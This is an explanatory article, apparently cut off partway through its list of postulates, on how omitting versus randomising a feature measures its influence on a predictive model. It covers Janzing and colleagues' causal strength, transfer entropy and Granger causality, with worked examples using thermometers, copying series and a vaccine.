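# Omitting versus randomising a feature to measure its causal influence on a predictive model: the critique by Janzing and colleagues

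## What does it mean to omit a feature, and what does it mean to randomise it?

A predictive model is a rule that uses several measurements, called features, to guess some quantity. Many people who build or audit such models measure how much each feature matters by ablation, which means removing or overwriting the feature and recording how much worse the predictions get. An analyst can omit the feature and predict as well as possible from the remaining ones, or randomise it by keeping the model unchanged and feeding it random values of that feature. These two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions.

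Suppose two thermometers on the same wall always agree. They show 10 degrees on half of all mornings and 20 on the other half, and the afternoon temperature always equals the morning reading. A forecast repeats the first thermometer's reading and ignores the second. If we omit the first thermometer, we can build an equally accurate forecast from the second, so by this test the first is worthless. If we keep the old forecast but randomise its input, giving it first-thermometer readings from randomly chosen days, it is wrong by 10 degrees half of the time. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same setup for its main example, with two inputs that are always equal and a model that depends on only one of them.

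X is the feature under study (the first thermometer), Z stands for the remaining features (the second thermometer), and Y is what the model predicts.

### Loss, information and causal graphs

A loss measures how bad a prediction was. Under squared error, a forecast that misses by 10 degrees has a loss of 100, so the randomised forecast above has an average loss of 50. Log loss, which suits models that give probabilities, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and one who gave it a quarter has a loss of two bits.

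Two features are dependent when knowing the value of one helps to predict the other. The thermometers are an extreme case, and the number of rooms in a house and its floor area are a milder one. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) use the house example in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* to show that analysts may reasonably disagree about how much credit dependent features deserve.

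Information theory quantifies such overlaps. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), measures uncertainty, and is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a two-headed coin. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the average drop in the entropy of Y from learning X. Each thermometer gives one bit of information about the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z), is the average drop from learning X when Z is already known. It is zero when X is the first thermometer's reading, Y is the afternoon temperature and Z is the second thermometer's reading, because the second reading already provides all the information about the temperature that the first does.

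Conditioning on another feature can increase mutual information. Suppose X and Z are the results of tossing two fair coins, and Y records whether they differ. X alone carries no information about Y, but it determines Y once Z is known, so I(X;Y) = 0 and I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses this example to show that a feature can be irrelevant by itself but relevant given the other features.

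Relative entropy, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q), measures how far a distribution Q is from the true distribution P. It equals the extra log loss from predicting with Q instead of P. For example, someone who mistakes a two-headed coin for a fair one incurs one extra bit of loss per toss. Mutual information is the special case where P is the joint distribution of two variables and Q is the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. For the thermometers, P assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two pairs of matching readings, while Q assigns 1/4 to each of the four possible pairs, so the relative entropy is again one bit.

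None of these quantities is defined in terms of causes. A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y when X influences Y directly. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that this means changing X from outside changes the distribution of Y even if someone holds every other variable fixed. In the graph for the thermometers, arrows run from the air temperature to both instruments, and another runs from the first instrument to the forecast. No arrow joins the two instruments, which agree because they have a common cause. The arrow from the first instrument ends at the forecast, a number in a computer, and not at the afternoon's weather, which no thermometer affects.

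Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes determine it, written P(y|x,z). Janzing and colleagues assume that the mechanism is defined even for combinations of causes that never occur. They acknowledge that nobody could learn what it gives for those combinations by observation alone. This is less of a problem for a forecast that runs on a computer, since anyone can type in 10 and 20 and look at the output.

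Observing a value and setting it are different things, and the difference matters for everything that follows. Take a second forecast, one that averages the two thermometers. On days when the first shows 20, so does the second, and the forecast is 20. Now warm the first thermometer by hand until it shows 20. The second still shows 10 on half of the days, and the average forecast is 17.5. In symbols, for a model f:

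- observing X = x: E[f | X = x] = Σ f(x,z) P(z|x)
- setting X to x: E[f | do(X = x)] = Σ f(x,z) P(z)

Both sums run over z. The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention, in which someone sets X from outside so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. The average forecast is 15, so from observation, a reading of 20 on the first thermometer appears to raise the forecast by 5 degrees. Only 2.5 of those degrees come from the first thermometer, and the other 2.5 come from the second, which rose with it.

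### Three operations

Strictly, omitting X means predicting Y with the best predictor that uses only Z. Nobody has that predictor in practice, so analysts approximate it with one of the first two procedures below. The third is a form of randomisation. In each case, the score is the average loss after the change minus the original model's average loss, E[ℓ(Y, f(X,Z))].

- Refitting: train a new model g that gets only Z. The new loss is E[ℓ(Y, g(Z))].
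- Conditional replacement: keep f. In each case, draw a substitute X′ from the distribution of X among cases with the same z, P(X|Z = z). The new loss is E[ℓ(Y, f(X′,Z))].
- Marginal replacement: keep f. Draw X′ from the overall distribution P(X) and ignore z. The formula for the new loss is the same, but X′ is now independent of Z.

Statisticians know refitting without X as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) gives the version people compute, which averages both losses over a test set and subtracts one average from the other. Marginal replacement usually means shuffling the X values among the cases, a technique Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (ensembles of decision trees).

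Conditional and marginal replacement are the two extremes of one family of methods. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for feature importance, describes the family by the set of features on which the replacement value is conditioned. Conditional replacement uses all the other features, and marginal replacement uses none. If X and Z are independent, P(X | Z = z) equals P(X), so the two methods are the same. The literature also calls conditional replacement observational and marginal replacement interventional. These names fit because averaging f over conditional draws gives E[f | Z = z], while averaging it over marginal draws gives E[f | do(Z = z)].

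*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal importance" to mean the gain from using X alone over using no features at all. This is unrelated to marginal replacement, and a feature can score well on it merely by correlating with something useful.

### Why the first two operations agree for an optimal model

For a model that predicts as well as possible, refitting is equivalent to conditional replacement, even though only refitting trains a new model.

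Start with squared error, and suppose f is optimal, which here means f(x,z) = E[Y|x,z]. The loss of any predictor g that uses only Z splits into two parts:

E[(Y − g(Z))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|Z])²] + E[(E[Y|Z] − g(Z))²]

The choice of g affects only the second part, which vanishes when g(Z) = E[Y|Z]. So that is the best predictor without X. Averaging in two stages, first over Y and then over X, gives

E[Y|Z] = E[ E[Y|X,Z] | Z ] = E[f(X,Z)|Z].

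The right-hand side is the old model's output averaged over conditional draws of X. A perfect refit would therefore give the same result as conditionally averaging f, which requires no training. By the same algebra, omitting X increases the error by E[Var(f(X,Z)|Z)], the amount by which the model's output still varies with X once Z is fixed.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that averaging the model's outputs over n draws before scoring gives an increase in loss 1 + 1/n times that from refitting without the feature. Scoring each draw separately therefore doubles the increase, because the true X and its substitute X′ both vary around the same mean. The factor approaches 1 as n grows.

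To put numbers on this, let the second thermometer disagree with the first on one day in ten, at random, and let the afternoon still follow the first. When the second shows 20, the best forecast without the first is 19. These are the increases in average squared error:

| Procedure applied to the first thermometer | Always agree | Agree on 9 days in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting with the best possible model | 0 | 9 |
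| Conditional replacement, outputs averaged | 0 | 9 |
| Conditional replacement, single draws | 0 | 18 |
| Marginal replacement, outputs averaged | 25 | 25 |
| Marginal replacement, single draws | 50 | 50 |

The values in the conditional rows depend on how well the second thermometer can substitute for the first. The values in the marginal rows do not change, because the forecast uses the first thermometer in the same way in both cases.

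The factor of two holds only on average over all days. *LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) shows that for an individual prediction, the single-draw score equals the squared change in the output from refitting, plus the variance of the output across conditional draws. In the right-hand column of the table, that variance is always 9. On a day when both instruments show 20, refitting moves the forecast by one degree, so the refitting score is 1 and the single-draw score is 10. On a day when the first shows 10 and the second 20, the scores are 81 and 90. Methods that rank features the same way overall can therefore rank them differently for a single prediction.

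Log loss leads to the same place. The optimal model now outputs the true probabilities P(y|x,z), and its average loss is H(Y|X,Z). Any predictor q that uses only Z has a loss of H(Y|Z) plus the average relative entropy between P(Y|Z) and q. That addition is never negative, so the best choice is P(y|z) itself, with a loss of H(Y|Z). Again this is a conditional average of the old model, P(y|z) = Σ P(y|x,z) P(x|z), with the sum over x. Subtracting the two losses gives the cost of omission:

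H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z) = I(X;Y|Z)

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) reaches the same result in a different way, by showing that the value of any set of features under log loss is its mutual information with Y plus a constant. Omitting the first thermometer lowers this value by about 0.47 bits for the pair that disagrees one day in ten, and by zero for the pair that always agrees.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that if omitting X does not increase the loss, then X and Y are independent given Z, provided the class of models is rich enough and the loss has the true distribution as its unique optimum. Log loss meets the second condition, but squared error does not, because the prediction that minimises it depends only on the mean of Y. If X changes the spread of Y but never its mean, omitting X does not increase the squared error, even though I(X;Y|Z) is positive.

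### What goes wrong with an imperfect model

Everything above assumed that f is optimal. If it isn't, E[f(X,Z)|Z] is still the best guess at the model's output from Z, but it may not be the best guess at Y.

Suppose two thermometers always give the same reading, and a faulty forecast adds 3 degrees to the first one's. Its squared error is 9 every day. Conditional replacement swaps each reading for an identical one, so the first thermometer's score is 0. Refitting trains a new model on the second thermometer, which removes the fault and gives a score of −9, as if the first thermometer had made the forecast worse. If the forecast instead always predicts 15, whatever the thermometers read, conditional replacement gives the first thermometer a score of 0, however much a better model could have gained from it. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert,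 Lundberg and Lee, 2020) distinguishes model-based predictive power, which is what a particular model gets out of a set of features, from universal predictive power, which is what the best possible model would get.

People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote the textbook author Christoph Molnar, who holds that refitting explains the learning algorithm and conditional replacement explains the fitted model, so nobody should compare their scores directly. They answer that both methods estimate the same property of the data, and that the fitted model is only a stand-in for the process that produced the data. This seems right for a scientist studying that process, but it isn't much help to an auditor who has to explain the faulty forecast and so needs to find the model's fault. *Explaining by Removing* also concedes that the assumption of an optimal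 model rarely holds. Conditional replacement adds an error of its own, because it requires estimating P(X|Z) from data.

### The critique

Dominik Janzing and his co-authors object to omission even when the model is perfect. Omitting X worsens prediction only to the extent that X carries information Z cannot supply, so when X and Z depend on each other, the drop in predictive performance can badly understate how strongly X influences Y. They propose measuring the influence by keeping the mechanism in place and feeding it values of X drawn independently of Z.

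Janzing and colleagues first made the argument in 2013 about arrows in causal graphs, where the mechanism is a natural process. In a 2019 paper, published in the AISTATS proceedings in 2020, they made a related argument about trained models and Shapley values, which score a feature by its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. The problem with omitting features was also known outside work on causal graphs. Covert and colleagues note that if two useful features are perfectly correlated, an ablation study with retrained models will find both unimportant. They addressed this by averaging over subsets of features rather than by randomising.

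Janzing and colleagues object to treating the drop in accuracy from omitting a feature as the strength of its influence. They do not object to another common use of omission, which is to detect whether there is any influence at all. The economist Clive Granger proposed such a test for time series in 1969. Under this test, X influences Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what the past of Y and of everything else already gives. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021), a study of models that predict how pedestrians, vehicles and athletes will move, lists three conditions for this inference: influences must take time to act, no hidden variable may drive several of the observed ones, and the prediction must use all the information in the past. The inference also assumes faithfulness, which rules out cases like exact copies, where a real influence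 leaves no statistical trace. Under these conditions, a drop in accuracy is sound evidence that an influence exists.

Makansi and colleagues, including Janzing, repeat that warning but report that it made little difference in their own case. On basketball data, deleting a player from the scene gave nearly the same scores as substituting a random player from another game. However, they deleted players from the input of an already trained model without retraining it, so their experiment compares two ways of overwriting an input and does not test refitting.

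## Why can omitting a feature miss a strong influence?

Granger's test can show that one time series influences another. Many people also use how much the first series improves prediction of the second as a measure of the influence's strength. This measure can be wrong, and the error is easy to calculate for time series. Janzing and colleagues give the failure of one such measure, transfer entropy, as one reason for defining a new one.

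### Granger causality and transfer entropy

Researchers say that a series X "Granger-causes" a series Y when it passes Granger's test, that is, when predictions of Y get worse without the past of X. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, give a linear and a general definition. In the linear one, the full prediction comes from a weighted sum of past values:

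Yₜ = c + Σ (αₖ Xₜ₋ₖ + βₖ Yₜ₋ₖ) + noise

Here k counts steps into the past, and any other measured series contribute similar terms. To predict Y without X, an analyst sets every αₖ to zero and refits the other weights, which is refitting without a feature, the past of X. In the general definition, X Granger-causes Y if the distribution of Yₜ given the entire past differs from its distribution given the entire past except that of X.

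Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, puts a number of bits on this difference. For two series it is

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y, past of X) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y).

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the increase in expected log loss when the past of X is omitted and Y is predicted from its own past alone. Barrett and Barnett (2013) note in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* that Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables.

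Transfer entropy gives the expected answer in simple cases. Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y always repeats the previous toss. The past of Y doesn't help predict Yₜ, and the past of X determines it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit.

These measures can be read causally only if, among other things, no hidden variable drives both series. A hidden intermediate step is less harmful. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) points out that if X acts on Y through an unmeasured variable, X still Granger-causes Y, and the only mistake would be to call the influence direct. Yuan and Shou add that weekly measurements of a daily process can hide an influence, and that measurement errors can hide real influences or create false ones.

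Faithfulness matters for concluding that there is no influence, and exact copies violate this assumption. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) defines faithfulness as the condition that if variables are statistically independent given some others, they must also be separated in the causal graph.

According to *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025), estimates of transfer entropy are rarely zero, even for completely uncorrelated series, so analysts need a significance test. *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) uses transfer entropy to look for parts of a power system whose use predicts shortages elsewhere. It compares each estimate with estimates from artificial series that share the statistical properties of the original source. It treats transfer entropy as a test statistic for Granger causality and explicitly not as a measure of causal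 effect.

### Two series that copy each other

The standard counterexample comes from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006; journal version 2008). Two series, X and Y, take the values 0 and 1. At every step, each takes the other's previous value. They start at (0,1) or (1,0) with equal probability, so one runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and the other 1, 0, 1, 0.

Y's next value is always the opposite of its last, so Y's past is enough to predict it. H(Yₜ | past of Y) is therefore zero, the past of X has no uncertainty left to remove, and transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Yet every value of Y comes from X, and flipping X would change Y at the next step. Ay and Polani propose a measure, information flow, that uses the probabilities interventions would produce instead of the observed ones. Here it equals one bit.

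Ay and Polani then describe a second system that produces the same sequences, but in which each series inverts its own last value and is unaffected by the other. Transfer entropy is again zero, but this time their own measure, information flow, is zero too. They count this in favour of information flow because it distinguishes two systems that look identical to an observer.

Janzing and colleagues discuss the same paradox, but they start both series at the same value, so neither ever changes. They measure causal strength by cutting a causal arrow, feeding random values into its open end, and calculating how much the joint distribution changes. The result here is one bit. But they concede that the example is "somewhat unfair", because no amount of observation could distinguish it from two series that don't interact.

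The concession seems right. Any number calculated from observations alone must be the same for both systems, so it is unreasonable to blame transfer entropy for failing to distinguish them. Causal strength does better only because whoever calculates it already knows the causal graph. But the example does show that a transfer entropy of zero doesn't prove there is no influence. Theorems that equate Granger causality with direct causation have to exclude such cases. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves one that does not require faithfulness, but its axioms must still rule out perfect mutual copying, where there are direct causes but no Granger causality.

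### Copying with occasional errors

To make the example fair, Janzing and colleagues let each copy fail with probability e, independently of the others (Example 7 in their paper). When X takes a wrong value, the error appears in Y one step later, whereas without interaction it would stay in X. With enough data, an observer can therefore tell whether X and Y interact.

Both measures follow from the binary entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), the uncertainty about an event with probability p.

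Someone who knows Xₜ₋₁ will predict Yₜ wrongly only if the last copy failed, so the remaining uncertainty is h(e). Someone who knows only the past of Y has to start from Yₜ₋₂, which went to X and came back. Two copies lie between Yₜ₋₂ and Yₜ, and the values differ if exactly one of the two failed (two failures cancel out). This has probability 2e(1−e). The difference between the two uncertainties is the transfer entropy:

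T(X→Y) = h(2e(1−e)) − h(e)

Causal strength is simpler. Xₜ₋₁ is the only direct cause of Yₜ, and in that case causal strength equals the mutual information between them. Y is 0 or 1 equally often, so this comes to

1 − h(e).

| Share of copies that fail (e) | Transfer entropy, bits | Causal strength, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
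| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When copying is unreliable, transfer entropy and causal strength are close. As copying becomes more reliable, transfer entropy rises to about 0.21 bits and then falls towards zero, while causal strength keeps rising towards one bit. A transfer entropy of 0.06 bits could therefore mean that Y almost always copies X, or that Y matches X only slightly more often than a coin toss would.

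At e = 0.01, a forecast of Y that uses X is wrong 1% of the time, and one that uses only Y's past is wrong 1.98% of the time, so omitting X adds about one mistake per hundred forecasts. If we keep the forecast that uses X but feed it coin tosses in place of X, it is wrong half of the time. Omission adds so few mistakes because X is a close copy of Y's earlier value, which makes Y's past a good substitute for X.

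Transfer entropy is still positive for every e between 0 and 0.5, so a Granger test with enough data would correctly detect the influence, but the size of the transfer entropy is a misleading measure of how strong that influence is.

One might object that the copying runs in a loop. The value that X passes to Y came from Y, so it isn't obvious that we should credit X with it. Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, make a general argument of this kind about the brain, where most regions are connected in both directions. They hold that one can divide a system's natural activity into causes and effects only when the causing part is autonomous, meaning that the other parts do not act back on it. By this standard, neither transfer entropy nor causal strength would measure the effect of X on Y in the copying example.

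*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives a variant that avoids the objection. X and Y both depend only on Y's last value, so X does not influence Y. A parameter controls how reliably both take the opposite of that value. When they always do, X and Y are equal after the first step. The past of X then predicts X perfectly, and the transfer entropy from Y to X is zero, even though Y alone determines X. The failure therefore occurs whenever the past of X duplicates the information in the past of Y, even without a loop.

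Ay traces the problem to leaving out an input. Averaging over the missing Y, given X, produces a rule that predicts X's present well from its past, but no mechanism in the system works that way. Ay calls this rule a ghost channel. The proposed fix is to condition only on the part of X's past that the real mechanism uses. In this example the mechanism uses none of it, so the measure reduces to the mutual information between Yₜ₋₁ and Xₜ, which rises to one bit as the mechanism becomes reliable.

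### The linear version and its simulations

Most applications of Granger causality use continuous measurements and linear models, and the gap is wider there. Janzing and colleagues replace the bits with two series that have a variance of 1 and follow

Xₜ = √(1−s²) Yₜ₋₁ + noise,  Yₜ = √(1−s²) Xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where the noise terms are Gaussian and independent, with variance s². As s shrinks, each series becomes a nearly exact copy of the other's last value.

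Given Xₜ₋₁, the variance of the error in predicting Yₜ is s². Given only the past of Y, noise has entered twice, so the variance is 2s² − s⁴. For Gaussian variables, transfer entropy, the information gained from Xₜ₋₁, is half the base-2 logarithm of the second variance divided by the first. As s shrinks, this ratio approaches 2 and transfer entropy approaches half a bit, while causal strength, log₂(1/s), grows without limit. At s = 1/2, transfer entropy is 0.40 bits and causal strength is 1 bit. At s = 1/1024, they are 0.50 bits and 10 bits.

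Janzing and colleagues simulated these series at ten noise levels, from s = 1/2 down to s = 1/1024, with 5,000 and then 50,000 time steps. They compared the exact causal strength with an estimate from the simulated data. To get the estimate, they fitted the linear equations, used shuffled inputs to generate the data that would arise with the arrows cut, and estimated the relative entropy from distances between neighbouring data points. The errors were large at s = 1/64 and below. Janzing and colleagues think this is probably because the true value diverges. As the noise vanishes, the observed pairs of values collapse onto a line, while the pairs with shuffled inputs still fill a plane.

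These simulations test whether one can estimate causal strength, not whether it is the right quantity to measure. The results are mixed, because the method becomes unreliable where causal strength and transfer entropy differ most. At s = 1/64, the exact causal strength is 6 bits and the exact transfer entropy is half a bit. An analyst with real data from such a system could tell that transfer entropy was too low, but not by how much.

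Too little random variation in a system also makes an influence harder to detect. A Granger test works only if X varies in ways that can't be predicted from the past of Y, which seldom happens in a nearly deterministic system. Yuan and Shou simulated two species, one of which influenced the other. They varied the random changes in the populations separately from the measurement errors, with 1,000 runs for each combination. When measurement errors grew, the test often gave the right answer only if the random changes in the populations were larger too.

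Software now makes it easy to calculate both kinds of measure on the same data. *TranCIT* (2025), a toolbox for studying short-lived interactions, calculates Granger causality, transfer entropy and a version of causal strength that can change over time.

### Two quantities with different uses

Defenders of transfer entropy mostly accept these calculations but reply that transfer entropy was never a measure of causal strength. Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish how much knowing the source helps predict the destination from how much changing the source changes the destination. They recommend transfer entropy for measuring information transfer and Ay and Polani's information flow for measuring causal effect.

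Their test case is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once by a fixed rule, which depends on a cell's own state and the states of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, which they chose, most of the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. The information flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour averages 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy averages only 0.080 bits when conditioned on 16 steps of the receiving cell's own past, or 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the receiving cell's other neighbour.

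Much of the difference between the two measures comes from the background, where each cell repeats the same sequence. The cell's own past predicts it, so transfer entropy nearly vanishes. But the cell needs its neighbours to keep up that sequence, and changing one of them would change the cell. At the gliders, transfer entropy is high, while information flow is no higher than in the background. Transfer entropy is therefore better for finding the gliders, and information flow is better for finding which cells affect which.

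The two measures nearly coincide, at 0.521 and 0.523 bits, when Lizier and Prokopenko condition on one step of the cell's own past instead of 16 and still condition on its other neighbour. The cell's only direct causes are its own last state and its neighbours' last states, but its earlier states can provide the same information as the neighbour under study.

This applies to the noisy copying example too. Yₜ₋₂ is not a direct cause of Yₜ, and if we stop conditioning on it, we get 1 − h(e), which equals the causal strength. So part of omission's apparent failure comes from conditioning on the wrong variables. But choosing the right ones requires knowing the causal graph, which is often what the analyst is trying to find out. Choosing the right variables also doesn't help when two direct causes duplicate each other. If a forecast averages two thermometers that always agree, both are direct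 causes, but omitting either one doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

Barrett and Barnett go further and defend the score of zero. Critics had described a system in which the past of one variable fully determines a second, and thought the second should still get a positive score for its influence on the first. Barrett and Barnett reply that zero is correct because the second variable is redundant and has no independent causal influence. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, likewise describe Granger causality as a predictive notion, and accuse other critics of misunderstanding what it can measure.

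Whether the redundant variable has an independent influence depends on what "independent" means. It adds no independent information for prediction, but if it appears in the equation for the first variable, changing it from outside will change the first variable, whatever the past was. Barrett and Barnett say Granger causality measures "causal effect", meaning the reduction in prediction error, while Lizier and Prokopenko use the phrase for the result of an intervention. Much of the dispute would disappear if everyone said which meaning they intended.

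### A separate criticism: influences that act only together

In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) also criticise transfer entropy, but their concern is sources that are informative only in combination, not the duplicate sources that worry Janzing and colleagues.

In their first example, X is a series of fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 whenever the previous values of X and Y differed and 0 otherwise. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit. But as in the earlier example of two coins, neither the past of X nor the past of Y alone gives any information about Yₜ, while the two together determine it. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow of information from X, because it attributes to X alone a bit that comes from X and Y together.

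In James and colleagues' second example, X and Y are series of coin tosses, and a third series, Z, is 1 whenever their last values differed. The transfer entropy to Z is zero from X and zero from Y, although together they determine Z completely. Also conditioning on the other source raises each score to one bit, so the scores add up to two bits although Z contains only one. The zeros are a weaker objection than this double counting, because Granger's definition already requires the analyst to include every relevant series. James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a variable removes the information that two sources share but adds the information that they provide only jointly, so it does not subtract the variable's influence.

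*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) discusses these examples and attributes the problem to Shannon's information measures, because they capture dependence without direction. This explanation seems too broad, since causal strength in the noisy copying example is also a Shannon measure, the mutual information between Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ, and it gives a sensible result.

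Randomisation does not solve the problem of joint influence, though. In the three-series example, if someone feeds the mechanism random values in place of X, Z becomes a coin toss unrelated to the real X and Y, and the causal strength of X is one bit. The causal strength is also one bit for Y and one bit for both arrows together, which is a problem if one expects the scores of separate causes to add up. James and colleagues suspected that Ay and Polani's information flow would have the same problem.

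## What does randomising a feature measure?

In the copying series, causal strength rose towards one bit while transfer entropy fell towards zero. Janzing and colleagues derive causal strength from a thought experiment. They picture each variable in a causal graph as an electronic device, and each arrow as a wire that carries the full value of one variable to another device. The strength of an arrow is the difference that cutting its wire would make.

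After the cut, the receiving device still needs an input, so Janzing and colleagues feed it random values from P(X), the overall distribution of X. They use P(X) because someone with access only to the cut can see how often each value of X arrives there, but not how X varies with the rest of the system. Drawing values from P(X|Z = z) instead would require access to Z as well.

The cut changes only what Y receives. X keeps its real value, and any other variable that X influences still gets that value. This differs from do(X = x), which sets X for the whole system.

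### Cutting an arrow and ignoring it

Suppose X and Z are the only direct causes of Y, and may depend on each other. Before the cut, the joint distribution is P(x,z) P(y|x,z). After the cut it is

P_cut(x,y,z) = P(x,z) P_cut(y|z), where P_cut(y|z) = Σ P(y|x′,z) P(x′).

The sum runs over x′, the random values. The mechanism is the same as before and only its input has changed. Causal strength is the relative entropy between the old joint distribution and the new one. The factor P(x,z) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

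C(X→Y) = D(P‖P_cut) = Σ P(x,y,z) log₂ [ P(y|x,z) / P_cut(y|z) ].

Causal strength is also the difference in log loss between two forecasters. One knows X, Z and the mechanism, and predicts Y with P(y|x,z). The other, which does worse, knows Z and the mechanism but puts random values in place of X and averages the results. Marginal replacement gives the same score under log loss when the model outputs the true probabilities and the analyst averages its outputs before scoring.

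If we draw x′ from P(x′|z) instead of P(x′), the sum becomes Σ P(y|x′,z) P(x′|z), which equals P(y|z). The relative entropy is then I(X;Y|Z), the same value we get by omitting the feature. Janzing and colleagues call this ignoring the arrow, which means leaving the system unchanged and describing it with a graph without the arrow.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vaccine. X is whether a person chooses to get vaccinated, Y is whether they catch the disease, and Z is their age. Old people ask for the vaccine more often because they are more afraid of infection, but it often fails to protect them. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age and intention.

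Janzing and colleagues give no numbers, so here are some invented ones. Half of the population is young and half is old.

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the vaccine | 10% | 90% |
| Infection rate with the vaccine | 10% | 40% |
| Infection rate without it | 50% | 50% |
| Overall infection rate when people choose | 46% | 41% |
| Overall infection rate when doses go out at random | 30% | 45% |

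The fourth row, P(y|z), is what an observer who knows people's ages but not their vaccinations would predict. The last row, P_cut(y|z), shows what happens when doses are distributed at random. This moves doses from the old, whom they help little, to the young, whom they help a lot, so infections fall sharply among the young and rise a little among the old. Omission gives the vaccine a score of 0.026 bits, while its causal strength is 0.069 bits.

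### How far apart the two measures are

To compare the two measures, multiply and divide by P(y|z) inside the logarithm:

log₂ [P(y|x,z) / P_cut(y|z)] = log₂ [P(y|x,z) / P(y|z)] + log₂ [P(y|z) / P_cut(y|z)]

The average of the left-hand side over P is causal strength. The average of the first term on the right is conditional mutual information, and the average of the second is another relative entropy. So

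C(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + D[P(Y|Z)‖P_cut(Y|Z)].

This is Theorem 4 in the 2013 paper. Relative entropy is never negative, so the loss from omission is never greater than causal strength. If X and Z are independent, P(x′|z) equals P(x′), the two predictions for Y are the same, and the second term is zero. If Z completely determines X, the first term is zero and causal strength equals the second term. In the vaccine example the terms are 0.026 and 0.043 bits.

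Suppose someone sends a bit Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The bit that arrives, X, differs from Z one time in ten. A warning light, Y, comes on when X and Z differ.

Someone who knows both bits can predict the light perfectly. Someone who knows only Z will give the light a 10% chance of being on and have an average loss of h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, so omitting X increases the loss by 0.47 bits. If we cut the wire from X to the light and feed in coin tosses instead, the light is on half of the time whatever Z is, so P_cut(y|z) = 1/2. The relative entropy from this to the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits. Causal strength is the sum of the two quantities, 0.47 + 0.53 = 1 bit.

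| Share of bits that arrive wrong | Cost of omission, bits | Second term, bits | Causal strength, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The light works the same way in every row. Only the relation between its two inputs changes, and causal strength stays at one bit.

The second term measures how much the relation between Z and the light would change if someone cut the wire. The light would then be on half of the time, so 50% would be the right forecast. A defender of omission could object that the second term is the extra loss from a bad forecast, and 50% is indeed a bad forecast while the wire is intact. Only one bit in ten arrives wrong, so nobody who knew Z and had watched the light for a while would give it a 50% chance of being on. Janzing and colleagues conclude from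 the theorem that conditional mutual information "underestimates causal strength". This is true by definition, but it is a criticism of omission only if the analyst wants to know causal strength.

The last row is the hardest to accept. When every bit arrives correctly, the light is always off, and yet the arrow from X to the light has a strength of one bit. Janzing and colleagues defend this result, because without the arrow the light would not stay off for both values of Z. That seems right if the question is what keeps the light off. If the question is where the variation in Y comes from, the result is odd, since Y does not vary. (It also depends on what the light would do if the bits differed, which in this case they never do.)

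### Five postulates, and what they exclude

To argue that causal strength is a good target, Janzing and colleagues list five properties that they expect of such a measure:

- P0. If an arrow has zero strength, the data must still fit the graph without that arrow. A graph fits when each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything else that it does not influence. The same goes for sets of arrows.
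- P1. If X→Y is the entire graph, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- P2. The strength of X→Y depends only on the mechanism of Y and on the joint distribution of Y's direct causes. It does not matter how those causes came to depend on each other, or what else Y influences.
- P3. The strength of X→Y is at least I(X;Y|Z), where Z stands for all the other direct causes of Y.
- P4. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every arrow in it.

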